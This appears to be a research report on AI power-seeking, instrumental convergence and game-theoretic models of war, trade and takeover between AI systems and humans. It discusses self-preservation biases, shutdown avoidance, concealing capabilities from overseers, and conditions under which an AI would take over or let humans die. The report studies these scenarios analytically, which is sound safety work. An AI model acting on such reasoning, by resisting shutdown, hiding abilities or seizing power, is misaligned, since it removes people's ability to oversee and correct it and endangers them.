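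Gallow does find three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance, which he proves for values drawn from a normal distribution. The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, and averages tend to be closer to the middle than single draws are, so a gamble is less likely to be either the best action or the worst. An agent choosing between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others will choose the toss about 30 per cent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 per cent.

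The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will lead it to choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it only one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

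The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In a game Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, nine are available only if the agent waits, so the probability that it waits on the first day is 90 per cent. The shutdown example has the same structure.

Gallow denies that a bias towards choices that allow more choices later amounts to a bias towards survival, even though staying on seems to be a clear case of such a choice. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with a round of roulette. So, other things being equal, an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance and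 sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option immediately. A plan to play three rounds and then stop has a 42 per cent chance of killing it.

The roulette game is unusual because the safe option leaves the agent with nothing further to decide. More often, an agent that is still running has more choices ahead of it than one that has been switched off. In those cases, Gallow's own result implies that a random agent is more likely than not to favour survival. His "even odds" apply to survival considered apart from the choices it keeps open. He accepts that survival and keeping choices open can coincide in particular decisions, but he doesn't estimate how often they do.

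### What it means to promote a goal

Another line of criticism, in Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, concerns the meaning of "promote". Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. The natural reading is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison.

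Several obvious baselines for judging whether an action promotes a goal fail. One is the probability of reaching the goal if the agent does nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the goal, yet it can't raise the probability above its own level. Another baseline is the probability just before the action. Sharadin imagines an academic who is 88 per cent likely to publish regularly, 10 per cent likely to publish sporadically and 2 per cent likely not to publish at all. The chances of tenure are 95, 75 and 0.1 per cent respectively, or about 91 per cent overall. Deciding to publish sporadically lowers the chance from 91 to 75 per cent, so on this baseline it works against getting tenure, even though it is far better than not publishing.

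Sharadin solves this by comparing actions with specific alternatives. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Bostrom's premise then becomes a different claim for each alternative. Acquiring extreme resources would plausibly promote almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but this is worrying only if those are an agent's only options. Sharadin likens it to the claim that a man named Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. That would be true whatever Brett wanted, unless he wanted to die, and it gives his neighbours no reason to avoid him.

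Sharadin thinks it is false that extreme resources, rather than moderate ones, promote almost any goal, which is the claim that would be dangerous in ordinary situations. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class is less likely to succeed with the million.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, the world fits its goal better after it has counted 99 per cent than after 50 per cent. On this account, acquiring resources doesn't promote the goal until the agent uses them to count sand. That seems too strict, since we would ordinarily regard buying a bucket to sort the sand as a step towards counting it. Supporters of this account usually add that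 an action can also promote a goal by raising the probability of success, which again requires a comparison.

The gum example is less decisive than it looks, because an agent that is never quite certain of success, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, always gains slightly from more resources. Sharadin argues elsewhere that any such reasons to seek more resources are probably very weak, so even a small disadvantage would outweigh them.

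Sharadin grants that *having* more resources may always be better for a goal with no upper limit, such as calculating digits of pi. But *pursuing* them may not be, because attempts to acquire extreme resources are harder and can fail more badly. This difference should matter less as an agent becomes more capable. Gallow objects to this kind of reply because a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that a superintelligence would face low costs means assuming something about its desires. His objection is fair for agents that might dislike the acts themselves. For the pi machine, though, every cost is a loss of digits, and a better planner can usually get the same resources while losing fewer.

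### Which positions give an agent more power

To use power to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do, we need to know which of its options give it more power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a general way to compare them. He represents an agent's choices as a branching tree that ends in a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. For example, an agent that can only toss a coin between outcomes A and B has one lottery available. If it can also choose A or B outright, it has every possible lottery between them available.

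Tarsney also draws the agent's values at random, but he assumes less about the draw than Gallow does. No outcome is more likely than another to have a high value, no range of values has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. The values need not be independent. He then proves how an agent with random values would choose between two positions, for four ways of defining "more power":

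| The stronger position's lotteries | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Include all of the other's, and more | More likely than not to choose the stronger position |
| Extend beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| Include a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Extend beyond a relabelled copy of the other's in every direction | More likely than not to choose it |

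Survival fits the definition in the table's top row fairly well. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can choose others too. All-purpose resources such as money and computing power come closer to the definition in the row below, since they may make the agent more effective at whatever it tries to do. Tarsney notes that an agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome for that kind of gain.

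These results are compatible with Gallow's roulette game. The safe option guarantees one particular outcome. An agent that starts playing can influence more outcomes but can't guarantee any of them within a fixed number of rounds, so none of Tarsney's definitions ranks either option above the other. Most real choices are like this, because each option makes some things possible and rules out others.

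Tarsney proves that a better definition of power can't remove this problem, because on his assumptions no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of every randomly generated agent. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of influence. It can *eliminate* one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or *boost* one outcome to a probability of 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

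Suppose an agent is easy to please and values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while making a good one more likely gives it 11/12. If the agent is instead hard to please and values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, eliminating a bad outcome gives it only 1/9, while boosting its favourite gives it 1/4. We can't say which influence is more powerful, or which one an agent is more likely to choose, without knowing something about how its values are distributed.

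The problem largely disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, because it could choose its favourite outcome. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as good.

Even then, an agent may not try if it already expects to do well or has a lot to lose by failing. Tarsney also points out that the convergence results may predict very little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing more is risky.

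Tarsney treats the results as evidence of a default tendency to seek power, without claiming that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. If most possible goals would give an agent reason to seek power, and it is hard to give an AI exactly the values we want, then we should not be extremely confident before deployment that the tendency is absent. He is unsure how hard it will be to give an AI those values. He also says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. This seems a better use for the theorems than predicting what a particular system will do, and Thorstad's objection about rearranged values has less force against it.

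### Displacement and elimination

An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from humans. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes competitive when people want different things and are unwilling to give way.

An AI with absolute power could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Humans would not give way on everything, and certainly not on their own survival, so the AI would have to be able to overrule them. Humans would then have lost control of their future, even if the AI never harmed anyone. The formal case for displacement is strongest for this level of power. An agent with random goals and a good chance of gaining absolute power would try to take it, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would lose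 too much by trying. The case is much weaker for smaller gains in power, because an agent might get them by trading with humans or working for them.

An agent that is able to kill all humans can still choose whether to do so while they are alive, but once they are extinct it may have no way to bring them back. The same preference for open options that leads an agent to avoid shutdown can therefore count against killing humans. That preference would give the agent a reason to kill them only if they were likely to take away more of its options than their extinction would.

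The biases Gallow identifies don't settle the question either. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to exterminate them could depend on how they responded, which would leave a great deal to chance. Humans threaten the agent's ability to keep its desires, but they might also help satisfy them. And other agents tend to create decisions for it to make, so a world without humans might offer fewer choices. Even if one of these biases favoured extermination, that might not make it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but the chance that any given person will pick 500,000,000 is still tiny.

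Yudkowsky and Soares claim that happy, living, free humans are not the best way to satisfy an AI's goals. This claim is about how an AI would use any power it gained. In the shutdown example, it means that humans survive in few of the outcomes the agent might choose. If that were true of real AI systems, elimination could be likely even if each particular way of bringing it about was unlikely. None of the theorems gives the proportion of outcomes in which humans survive. To estimate it, we would need to know what such systems value and what they would gain or lose by removing humans.

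## Whether removing humans would pay: war, trade and irreversibility

People respond to what they expect an AI to do. They can offer it a deal, threaten to fight, or attack first. An AI that reasons well has to take these responses into account, but one that weighs takeover against cooperation in the way described earlier treats human resistance as a fixed risk.

### Why both sides usually lose by fighting

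In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that both would prefer.

Suppose an AI and humanity both want the world's electricity supply, which we can count as a prize of 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The AI would win with probability 0.9, and war would cost each side 0.05 of the prize. The AI can therefore expect 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from war, and humans can expect 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. Any split that gives the AI between 0.85 and 0.95 is better for both sides than fighting. More generally, if the AI would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the AI *a* and humans *h*, both sides prefer any split in which the AI's share lies between

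*p* − *a* and *p* + *h*

Being stronger doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to fight, because it can demand a larger share and humans who know the odds should agree.

This is a better argument against elimination than against displacement. In the example, humans keep between 5 and 15 per cent of a supply that they used to control entirely. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 99.9 per cent and its losses from war were worth only 0.1 per cent of the supply, it would reject any deal that left humans more than 0.2 per cent.

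The argument also assumes that each side acts as a single agent, that the value of a share is proportional to its size, and that the two sides can divide the prize however they like. It further assumes that they agree about who would probably win and that each can trust the other to keep to the deal. Fearon explained war between rational states mainly by the failure of these last two assumptions.

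### Disagreement about who would win

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both assumptions are especially likely to fail between humans and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate other agents' decisions, and have roughly human-level power. They need not have a government, and could be one powerful agent, a swarm of copies or a large corporation. A war with them could be a civil war. He leaves out systems that are dramatically stronger than humans, because they would lose too little in a war for it to matter to them.

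Suppose the AI still thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but humans think its chance is only 60 per cent. The AI will not accept less than 0.85. Humans expect 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 from war, so they will not concede more than 0.65. No split satisfies both. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 0.1, the combined cost of the war.

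Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds in a war between humans and AIs would be hard to estimate. We can infer little about a system's chances in a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might not harm a machine, and nobody knows how much an AI would gain from making decisions far faster than people can.

Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, because the two sides might be uncertain in the same way. If both were too pessimistic about their own chances, the range of acceptable deals would widen. His case therefore depends on reasons for expecting each side to be too optimistic. People who think of AI as a tool may not consider that it could win, or that they might have to bargain with it. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when nobody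 can measure an AI's abilities well.

### When the balance of power is changing

Even if both sides know the odds, a deal can fail because the odds will change. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize of 1. The AI would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period and a 90 per cent chance in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period gets both prizes. Each side again loses 0.05 of every prize at stake in a war.

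If humans fight immediately, they can expect 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 in each period, or 1.30 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second period the AI could expect 0.85 from war, so it will leave humans at most 0.15.

| What humans do | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight immediately | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Keep the peace on the best terms they can expect | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
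| Accept a binding promise of 0.70 in each period | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

Even if the AI gave humans everything in the first period, that would not be enough to prevent war. A binding promise would prevent it. If the AI could guarantee humans 0.70 in each period, it would keep 0.60 in total, more than the 0.50 it could expect from an early war. But once the AI is strong, it would do better by breaking the promise, and humans know this in advance.

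In this example, humans are the side with a reason to start the war. An AI that foresaw their reasoning might attack first or hide its growing capabilities. So a war could happen even if neither side wanted one and both understood the situation perfectly.

The size of the change matters. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.75, humans could get up to 0.30 in the second period, and the AI could just match what they expected from war by giving them the whole of the first prize. Goldstein therefore proposes that developers cap increases in AI capabilities. He also thinks sudden changes are more dangerous than gradual ones, and gives three reasons to expect rapid change: developers keep training systems with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems may help to build better ones. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as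 an example of a state acting before a rival became stronger.

Some deals would change the balance of power. If humans and an AI negotiated over its off switch, for example, an AI that agreed to keep the switch would weaken its position in every later negotiation. Gaining a right to improve itself would strengthen that position. Compromise on either issue is hard because even a partial concession gives one side more power to reopen the agreement.

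Goldstein also considers what would happen after a war began. Both sides might prefer a limited war to a total one, but neither would want to be the only one to hold back. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes limited wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no territory or civilians, which would leave fewer boundaries that both sides could respect.

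### A condition for peace

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) presents a more pessimistic model, with one AI, one human authority and no negotiation. The AI receives a reward of 1 in each period it runs, and in each period the authority permanently switches it off with probability *q*. The AI can avoid this risk by taking over, which always succeeds but reduces its total reward by *C*.

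As in the formal results on power, γ measures the AI's patience. The AI's expected reward from cooperating is

1/(1 − γ(1 − *q*))

Its expected reward from taking over immediately is

γ/(1 − γ) − *C*

Taking over is therefore worthwhile only if its cost is below

*C*\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *q*))

If γ is 0.99 and there is a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period, the threshold is about 48.75, so the AI should take over unless its losses from doing so would exceed about 49 periods of reward. If γ is 0.9 and the risk is 10 per cent, the threshold is only about 3.7. An AI with a γ of 0.5 wouldn't take over even without such losses and with a 50 per cent risk of shutdown in each period, because it discounts future reward too heavily.

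Saklakov then treats humans as a second player, who can trust the AI or try to shut it down first. He concludes that stable peace is possible only if the AI would be worse off after taking over. If it would gain, humans who know this have a reason to act first. An aligned AI meets the condition because it gives enormous negative weight to harming humans. An AI without such values might also meet it if a takeover would cause it large enough practical losses.

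Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee peace. If each side expects the other to attack, both may do better by attacking first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. Humans would also need to know that the AI had no incentive to take over, which Saklakov argues could be extremely hard to calculate for a complex system.

In this model, the only benefit of a takeover is that it ends the risk of shutdown. If humans were certain never to switch the AI off, it would have no reason to take over, even if doing so were free. But for an AI with a γ of 0.99, a free takeover becomes worthwhile once the risk of shutdown exceeds about 1 in 10,000 per period.

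The model is a poor guide to what humans could offer. Suppose an AI with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown and would lose 30 units of reward in taking over, for a net gain of 18.75. It would do better to cooperate if humans could credibly promise to increase its reward by about 38 per cent for as long as it did so, and if it couldn't get that increase by force. Saklakov also assumes that takeover always succeeds, which makes conflict look more attractive than it would be to an AI that might lose, but he leaves out the resources that a successful takeover could bring.

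Saklakov also claims that almost any misaligned AI would have an incentive to confront humans, and cites Turner and colleagues' theorems on power in support. Those theorems show a weaker result about which options are best for most rearrangements of an agent's rewards. His own examples include agents that have no concern for humans but would do better to cooperate with them, because they would lose too much by confronting them.

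### Giving AI systems legal rights

One proposal for making cooperation more attractive is to let AI systems own things and make enforceable agreements. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein develop it in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), an article on how law affects the risk of conflict. They consider AI systems that can pursue long-term plans in the real world and have goals humans don't want them to have.

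*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that under present law, humans and such systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The paper proposes giving AI systems rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. The two sides could then make many small exchanges that benefit both. An earlier version of the paper adds that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one the law gives some animals, would have little effect.

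Repeated trade can make attacking irrational because an attack would sacrifice all future exchanges. Suppose an AI gains 1 from trade in each period and could gain 20 once by attacking. If there is a 98 per cent chance after each period that trade will continue, the AI can expect a total of 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 from trading, so it should not attack. A right not to be harmed would not provide this future income.

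In the example, the remedy stops working if the gain from each exchange falls to 0.1, because trade is then worth only 5 in total and attacking is better. Salib and Goldstein therefore exclude the most capable systems from their proposal, since these might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. Another problem is that humans who can grant property rights can usually repeal them. The rights would reassure an AI only if it expected courts and governments to keep respecting them when this was inconvenient.

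Researchers dispute whether the starting point is a prisoner's dilemma. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, report that Totschnig models the situation as an assurance game, in which both sides do best if they both cooperate, and each attacks only because it fears the other. Totschnig argues that if there is a moderately high chance that the AI wants to cooperate, humanity's best option is to surrender first. Mossakowski and Grass think this is too pessimistic, because a game with one move for each side leaves out everything people could do over time to show that they are willing to cooperate.

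The two games need different remedies. If an AI prefers peace as long as humans don't attack it, a reliable signal that they won't may be enough to prevent conflict. But if it would prefer to attack peaceful humans, it would only learn from such a signal that attacking is safe. Legal rights are meant to address this harder case by giving the AI something it would lose if it attacked.

### Would humans have anything left to sell?

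People who expect trade to protect humans often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can complete either 100 designs or 10 repairs, while a human can complete either one design or one repair. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only one. If the AI gives the human five designs in exchange for a repair, both gain, because the AI gives up five designs instead of 10 and the human gets five designs instead of one.

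This shows that exchange can be worthwhile, but not that the human will earn enough to live on. The AI will never give more than 10 designs for a repair, because it could do the repair itself in the six minutes it takes to make 10 designs. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $5 an hour, the human's hour of work is worth at most 50 cents. If the cost of running the AI falls to 50 cents an hour, that maximum falls to 5 cents. Someone who needs to earn $1 an hour for food and shelter can't survive on either wage, even though she still has a comparative advantage in repairs.

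The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that most humans might still have well-paid jobs, because the total amount of AI is limited by the supply of computers. If there are too few computers to do everything, it may be worth paying humans well to do some of the work so that the AI can do something more valuable. But he acknowledges that if people can turn energy into more computing power, it could be more profitable to give AI the energy that humans need to stay alive.

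Comparative advantage also takes ownership for granted. It compares trade with no trade, so it leaves open whether the AI would gain more by taking what the human owns. Suppose the human's land is worth 100 to the AI, seizing it would cost 20, and trading with the human would bring in 5. The AI would gain 80 by seizing the land, so the chance to trade would not deter it.

### When the AI no longer needs humans

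*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents the most detailed case against relying on trade. Mutualism is a biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Aydin Mohseni asks whether humans would remain at least as well off as they were before AI, even after AI became far more capable than them.

He distinguishes two baselines for judging how well humans do: what they had before AI existed, and what they would get if negotiations with the AI broke down. Bargaining guarantees them only the second, which could be much worse. An AI that bought up land and energy might leave humans so badly off without an agreement that they would accept terms far below what they used to have. The agreement could be peaceful and better for both sides than no agreement, yet still leave humans worse off than if they had never built the AI.

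In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If the AI doesn't care about humans, there are two reasons it might give them a share. It may depend on their work and infrastructure, or they may be able to damage what it values if talks fail. Humans can stay above their old standard of living only if

*n* < (1 − *i*) + *k*

Here *n* is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before. The AI's independence, *i*, is the fraction of its output it could produce without humans, and *k* is the damage humans could do if talks fail, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output.

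In the version Mohseni uses for his calculations, AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so people need less. If it makes resources five times as productive, humans need a fifth of them to be as well off as before AI. Suppose humans can't damage the AI. If it could produce half its output without them, it would be willing to give them up to half the resources, which is more than enough. If it could produce 90 per cent without them, it would give them at most 10 per cent, which is too little. Once it doesn't need them at all, they can keep a fifth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output.

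An AI that still depends on humans may also pay them less than they are worth to it. If it has all the bargaining power, it will pay only what keeps people working or what they would get without a deal, whichever is more. It may do better still by making suppliers compete. If several identical groups of humans can supply what it needs, they will undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. But whoever controlled all the advanced chips might do well for a long time, while everyone else had little to bargain with. Competition between AI systems would raise human pay, but no higher than the value of what humans contribute.

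Mohseni's model also has a version of the power shift. Humans can stop the development of more capable AI while they still have some control, and doing so is rational if they expect later bargains to be bad enough. Stopping can leave both sides worse off than a credible promise would. But if humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, as long as it values continuing and is unlikely enough to get caught. Even an aligned AI may do this in the model, so concealment would not show that a system was hostile.

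If neither dependence nor threats protect humans, the AI has to care about them. Suppose an AI that no longer needs humans gives some weight to their welfare and the rest to its own goal. To keep them as well off as before, the weight on their welfare must be more than

*Kn*/(*Kn* + *b*)

where *K* is how much the AI can achieve with one unit of resources, and *b* is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in Mohseni's calculations. If *K* is 10 and humans need a fifth of the resources, the weight must be more than 76 per cent. If *K* is 1,000, it must be more than 99.7 per cent. The exact percentages depend on how we measure the two kinds of value, but the required weight approaches 100 per cent as long as the AI's use for resources grows without limit compared with what humans need.

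That last condition matters a great deal, because an AI with a goal it can fully satisfy need not care nearly as much about humans. The weight also does not approach 100 per cent if technology reduces the resources humans need as fast as it increases what the AI can do with those resources. Mohseni doubts that this would continue, because technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far.

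Mohseni also argues that competition between AI systems could favour misaligned ones. Suppose well-aligned systems leave 20 per cent of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30 per cent of their resources, misaligned systems still keep 85 per cent on average, compared with 80 per cent for aligned ones. In Mohseni's model, misaligned systems will therefore spread. The result assumes that systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Developers could prevent it by choosing which systems to copy, provided that they could tell which were aligned.

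Many of the model's conclusions follow from trends that Mohseni assumes. He supposes that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on humans and bargain more effectively, while humans will become less able to harm it and will lose more if talks fail. If new kinds of work that only humans can do keep appearing, the AI's dependence on them need not end. He also accepts the objection that an AI that doesn't need humans may leave them alone. They would then stop benefiting from the relationship but keep what they had. To show that they would be worse off, we also have to assume that the AI wants something they have or need.

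Something useful can be lost once a substitute for it appears. Mohseni notes that a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, which most complex organisms depend on, after it acquired another way to do an essential job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after farmers and travellers switched to tractors and motor vehicles. Horses are an imperfect comparison because, unlike humans, they never owned the farms or wrote the laws. Mohseni replies that laws help only if someone enforces them. If a powerful AI enforces them, humans depend on its values, and if the law is a constraint built into the AI, that constraint is a form of alignment.

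In the model, humans fare badly if their standard of living falls below its old level, which could happen while billions of them remained alive, so none of this is a prediction of extinction.

### Hume, Gauthier and creatures who can't resist

Hume considered an extreme case of this inequality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us suffer for mistreating them. He thought the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing that we wanted to take.

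Hume held this because he thought property rules exist to serve people who need one another's cooperation. If one side can take whatever it wants, it gains nothing from accepting such rules. He thought humans stood in this relation to animals. He also thought that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to those peoples, and to abandon justice and humanity. A stronger party can therefore be wrong about how weak the others are, or treat its strength as permission to ignore them.

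If humans became the weaker creatures, Hume's laws of humanity would offer them some protection only if the AI had something like human sympathy. For Hume, gentle treatment comes from benevolence, which someone can feel without expecting anything in return. An AI indifferent to humans would lack both this feeling and a self-interested reason to respect their property.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality itself from self-interest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that moral rules are those that rational people would accept because everyone does better by following them. A person who breaks promises whenever it benefits them may find that nobody will make agreements with them. So if people can tell who keeps promises, it can be rational to become someone who keeps them to others who do the same, even when breaking one would bring a larger gain.

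In the two-period example of the power shift, an AI that humans knew would keep its promises could get 0.60 without a war, while an AI they couldn't trust could expect only 0.50 from fighting. A machine that could let others inspect its motives might be able to prove its reliability in a way that people can't. Mohseni recommends that humans secure binding commitments while they still have the power to stop AI development. Such commitments would work only if the AI has a reason to make them before it becomes strong and humans have some way to verify them.

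Gauthier also argued that a fair agreement should not start from what one side has gained by making the other worse off. That would rule out a bargain in which an AI deprives humans of energy and then sells it back to them. But he accepted that if two parties are very unequal, the stronger may benefit most by coercing the weaker, and that under his theory it would then have no reason to stop. The theory also doesn't protect those who can't take part in cooperation for mutual benefit, and Gauthier included animals in that group.

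Any argument that an AI should spare humans because it benefits from doing so works only while the benefit lasts, and only for the humans who help provide it. Mutual advantage alone therefore can't give people moral claims that don't depend on being useful. People may still have such claims on other grounds, so a powerful AI might do wrong by killing humans it doesn't benefit from.

### Caution about an irreversible choice

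An AI that expected no further benefit from humans might still be unsure that it was right. Extinction is hard to undo, so even a small chance of needing humans later could be a reason to keep them alive. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter that gives reasons of this kind to a future AI that neither loves nor hates us. Its main argument is that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, including perhaps some reason to want humans.

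To illustrate the argument, suppose it would take the AI 1 unit of resources to keep humans alive and 1,000 to recreate them, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it will need them. Keeping them then uses 1 unit and saves an expected 10. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, an earlier appeal of the same kind, compares two very small quantities. In a discussion of it, Turchin explains that he thinks the atoms in human bodies are worth extremely little to an AI, so even a small benefit from preserving humans could be worth more.

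Mossakowski and Grass suggest that humans could interest an AI through their creativity, empathy and capacity to surprise. Another letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, proposes that humans might notice blind spots in a superintelligence's thinking. An AI that had only ever checked its reasoning by itself might reasonably value a mind that worked differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans are very unlikely to be the best way to get any of these things. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had an odd idea of symmetry that only humans could satisfy, it could breed the most symmetrical people and store them using few resources. Farmers have treated chickens this way.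 They needed chickens to produce eggs but cared mainly about the number of eggs, so they kept the birds in terrible conditions and bred them to lay more.

This reply is persuasive for an AI that knows exactly what it wants from humans and how to get it elsewhere. It is weaker against the argument from uncertainty, because the AI may not yet know what it would have to copy. But that uncertainty could protect humans only temporarily. One reader of Miller and colleagues' letter, answering as an AI that wanted only to make squiggles, said it would keep humans around while it was still working out its strategy and stop once it knew they were no help.

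Miller and colleagues also argue in the letter that other agents might find out how the AI treated humans. They suggest that it might one day meet other powerful AI systems or alien civilisations, which would trust it less if it had killed its creators and taken their property. Humans might have built another AI that shares their values and is hiding. The AI might even be in a simulation designed to test how it behaves when it thinks it has power over humans. If it failed, those running the simulation could punish it or switch it off.

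An AI could give these possibilities some weight without finding them decisive. To compare them with the benefits of removing humans, it would need to estimate how likely each observer is to exist and what that observer wants. An alien civilisation might object to the killing, but it might also be a machine civilisation that removed its own creators. Someone running a simulation might be testing for kindness or for something else. If the AI has no evidence to favour one story over its opposite, the two may roughly cancel out.

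The argument about human-built tests is stronger, because people do test AI systems in artificial situations. An AI that often couldn't tell a test from reality would have a practical reason to behave well in both. But if it learned to tell them apart, it would lose that reason in the cases where it had real power. Another reader of the letter worried that telling an AI it might be in a simulation could make it more deceptive.

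Most of these reasons also don't require the AI to leave eight billion people alive and free. If it might need human genes, stored embryos could be enough. If it might need human knowledge, it could keep records. If it wanted to study living minds or show visitors that it had not exterminated its creators, it could keep a few thousand people somewhere secure. Miller and colleagues partly concede this point when they ask an AI determined to kill everyone to at least make sure it can bring humans back.

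The earlier calculation can include this option. Suppose an archive requires only 0.01 units from the AI and provides 99 per cent of the benefit of keeping humanity alive. The archive then has an expected value of 9.9 − 0.01 = 9.89, while a living humanity has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so by this calculation the AI should keep the archive and let the people die. One could object that records leave out things nobody thought to record, and that an uncertain AI should worry about those omissions. That would be a reason to keep some people alive, but a small population might be enough.

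A small population would also be easier to control. A few thousand captives probably couldn't build the rival superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would fear. An AI that gave weight to both this danger and the value of keeping its options open would have reason to end human freedom without causing human extinction. One reader of Miller and colleagues' letter similarly worried that such reasons might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving them lives worth living.

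## Whether a good reasoner would keep a goal that harms humans

This report has so far assumed that the AI's goal stays fixed, and has considered only what would serve it. Many people who hear about the pi machine object to this assumption. They think a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would notice that more digits of pi are not worth a city full of lives, and would pursue a better goal.

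*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the usual reply that an AI would use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. This is true by definition if intelligence is only skill at achieving goals. But a machine that could outwit every human might need broader intelligence, which could include the ability to judge goals.

### Two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop this objection into a dilemma. They reconstruct the case for AI danger as an argument with two premises:

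1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon dispute an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. They think both of its premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities to a greater degree. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence doesn't help, they argue, because the second premise would then be true only of that part.

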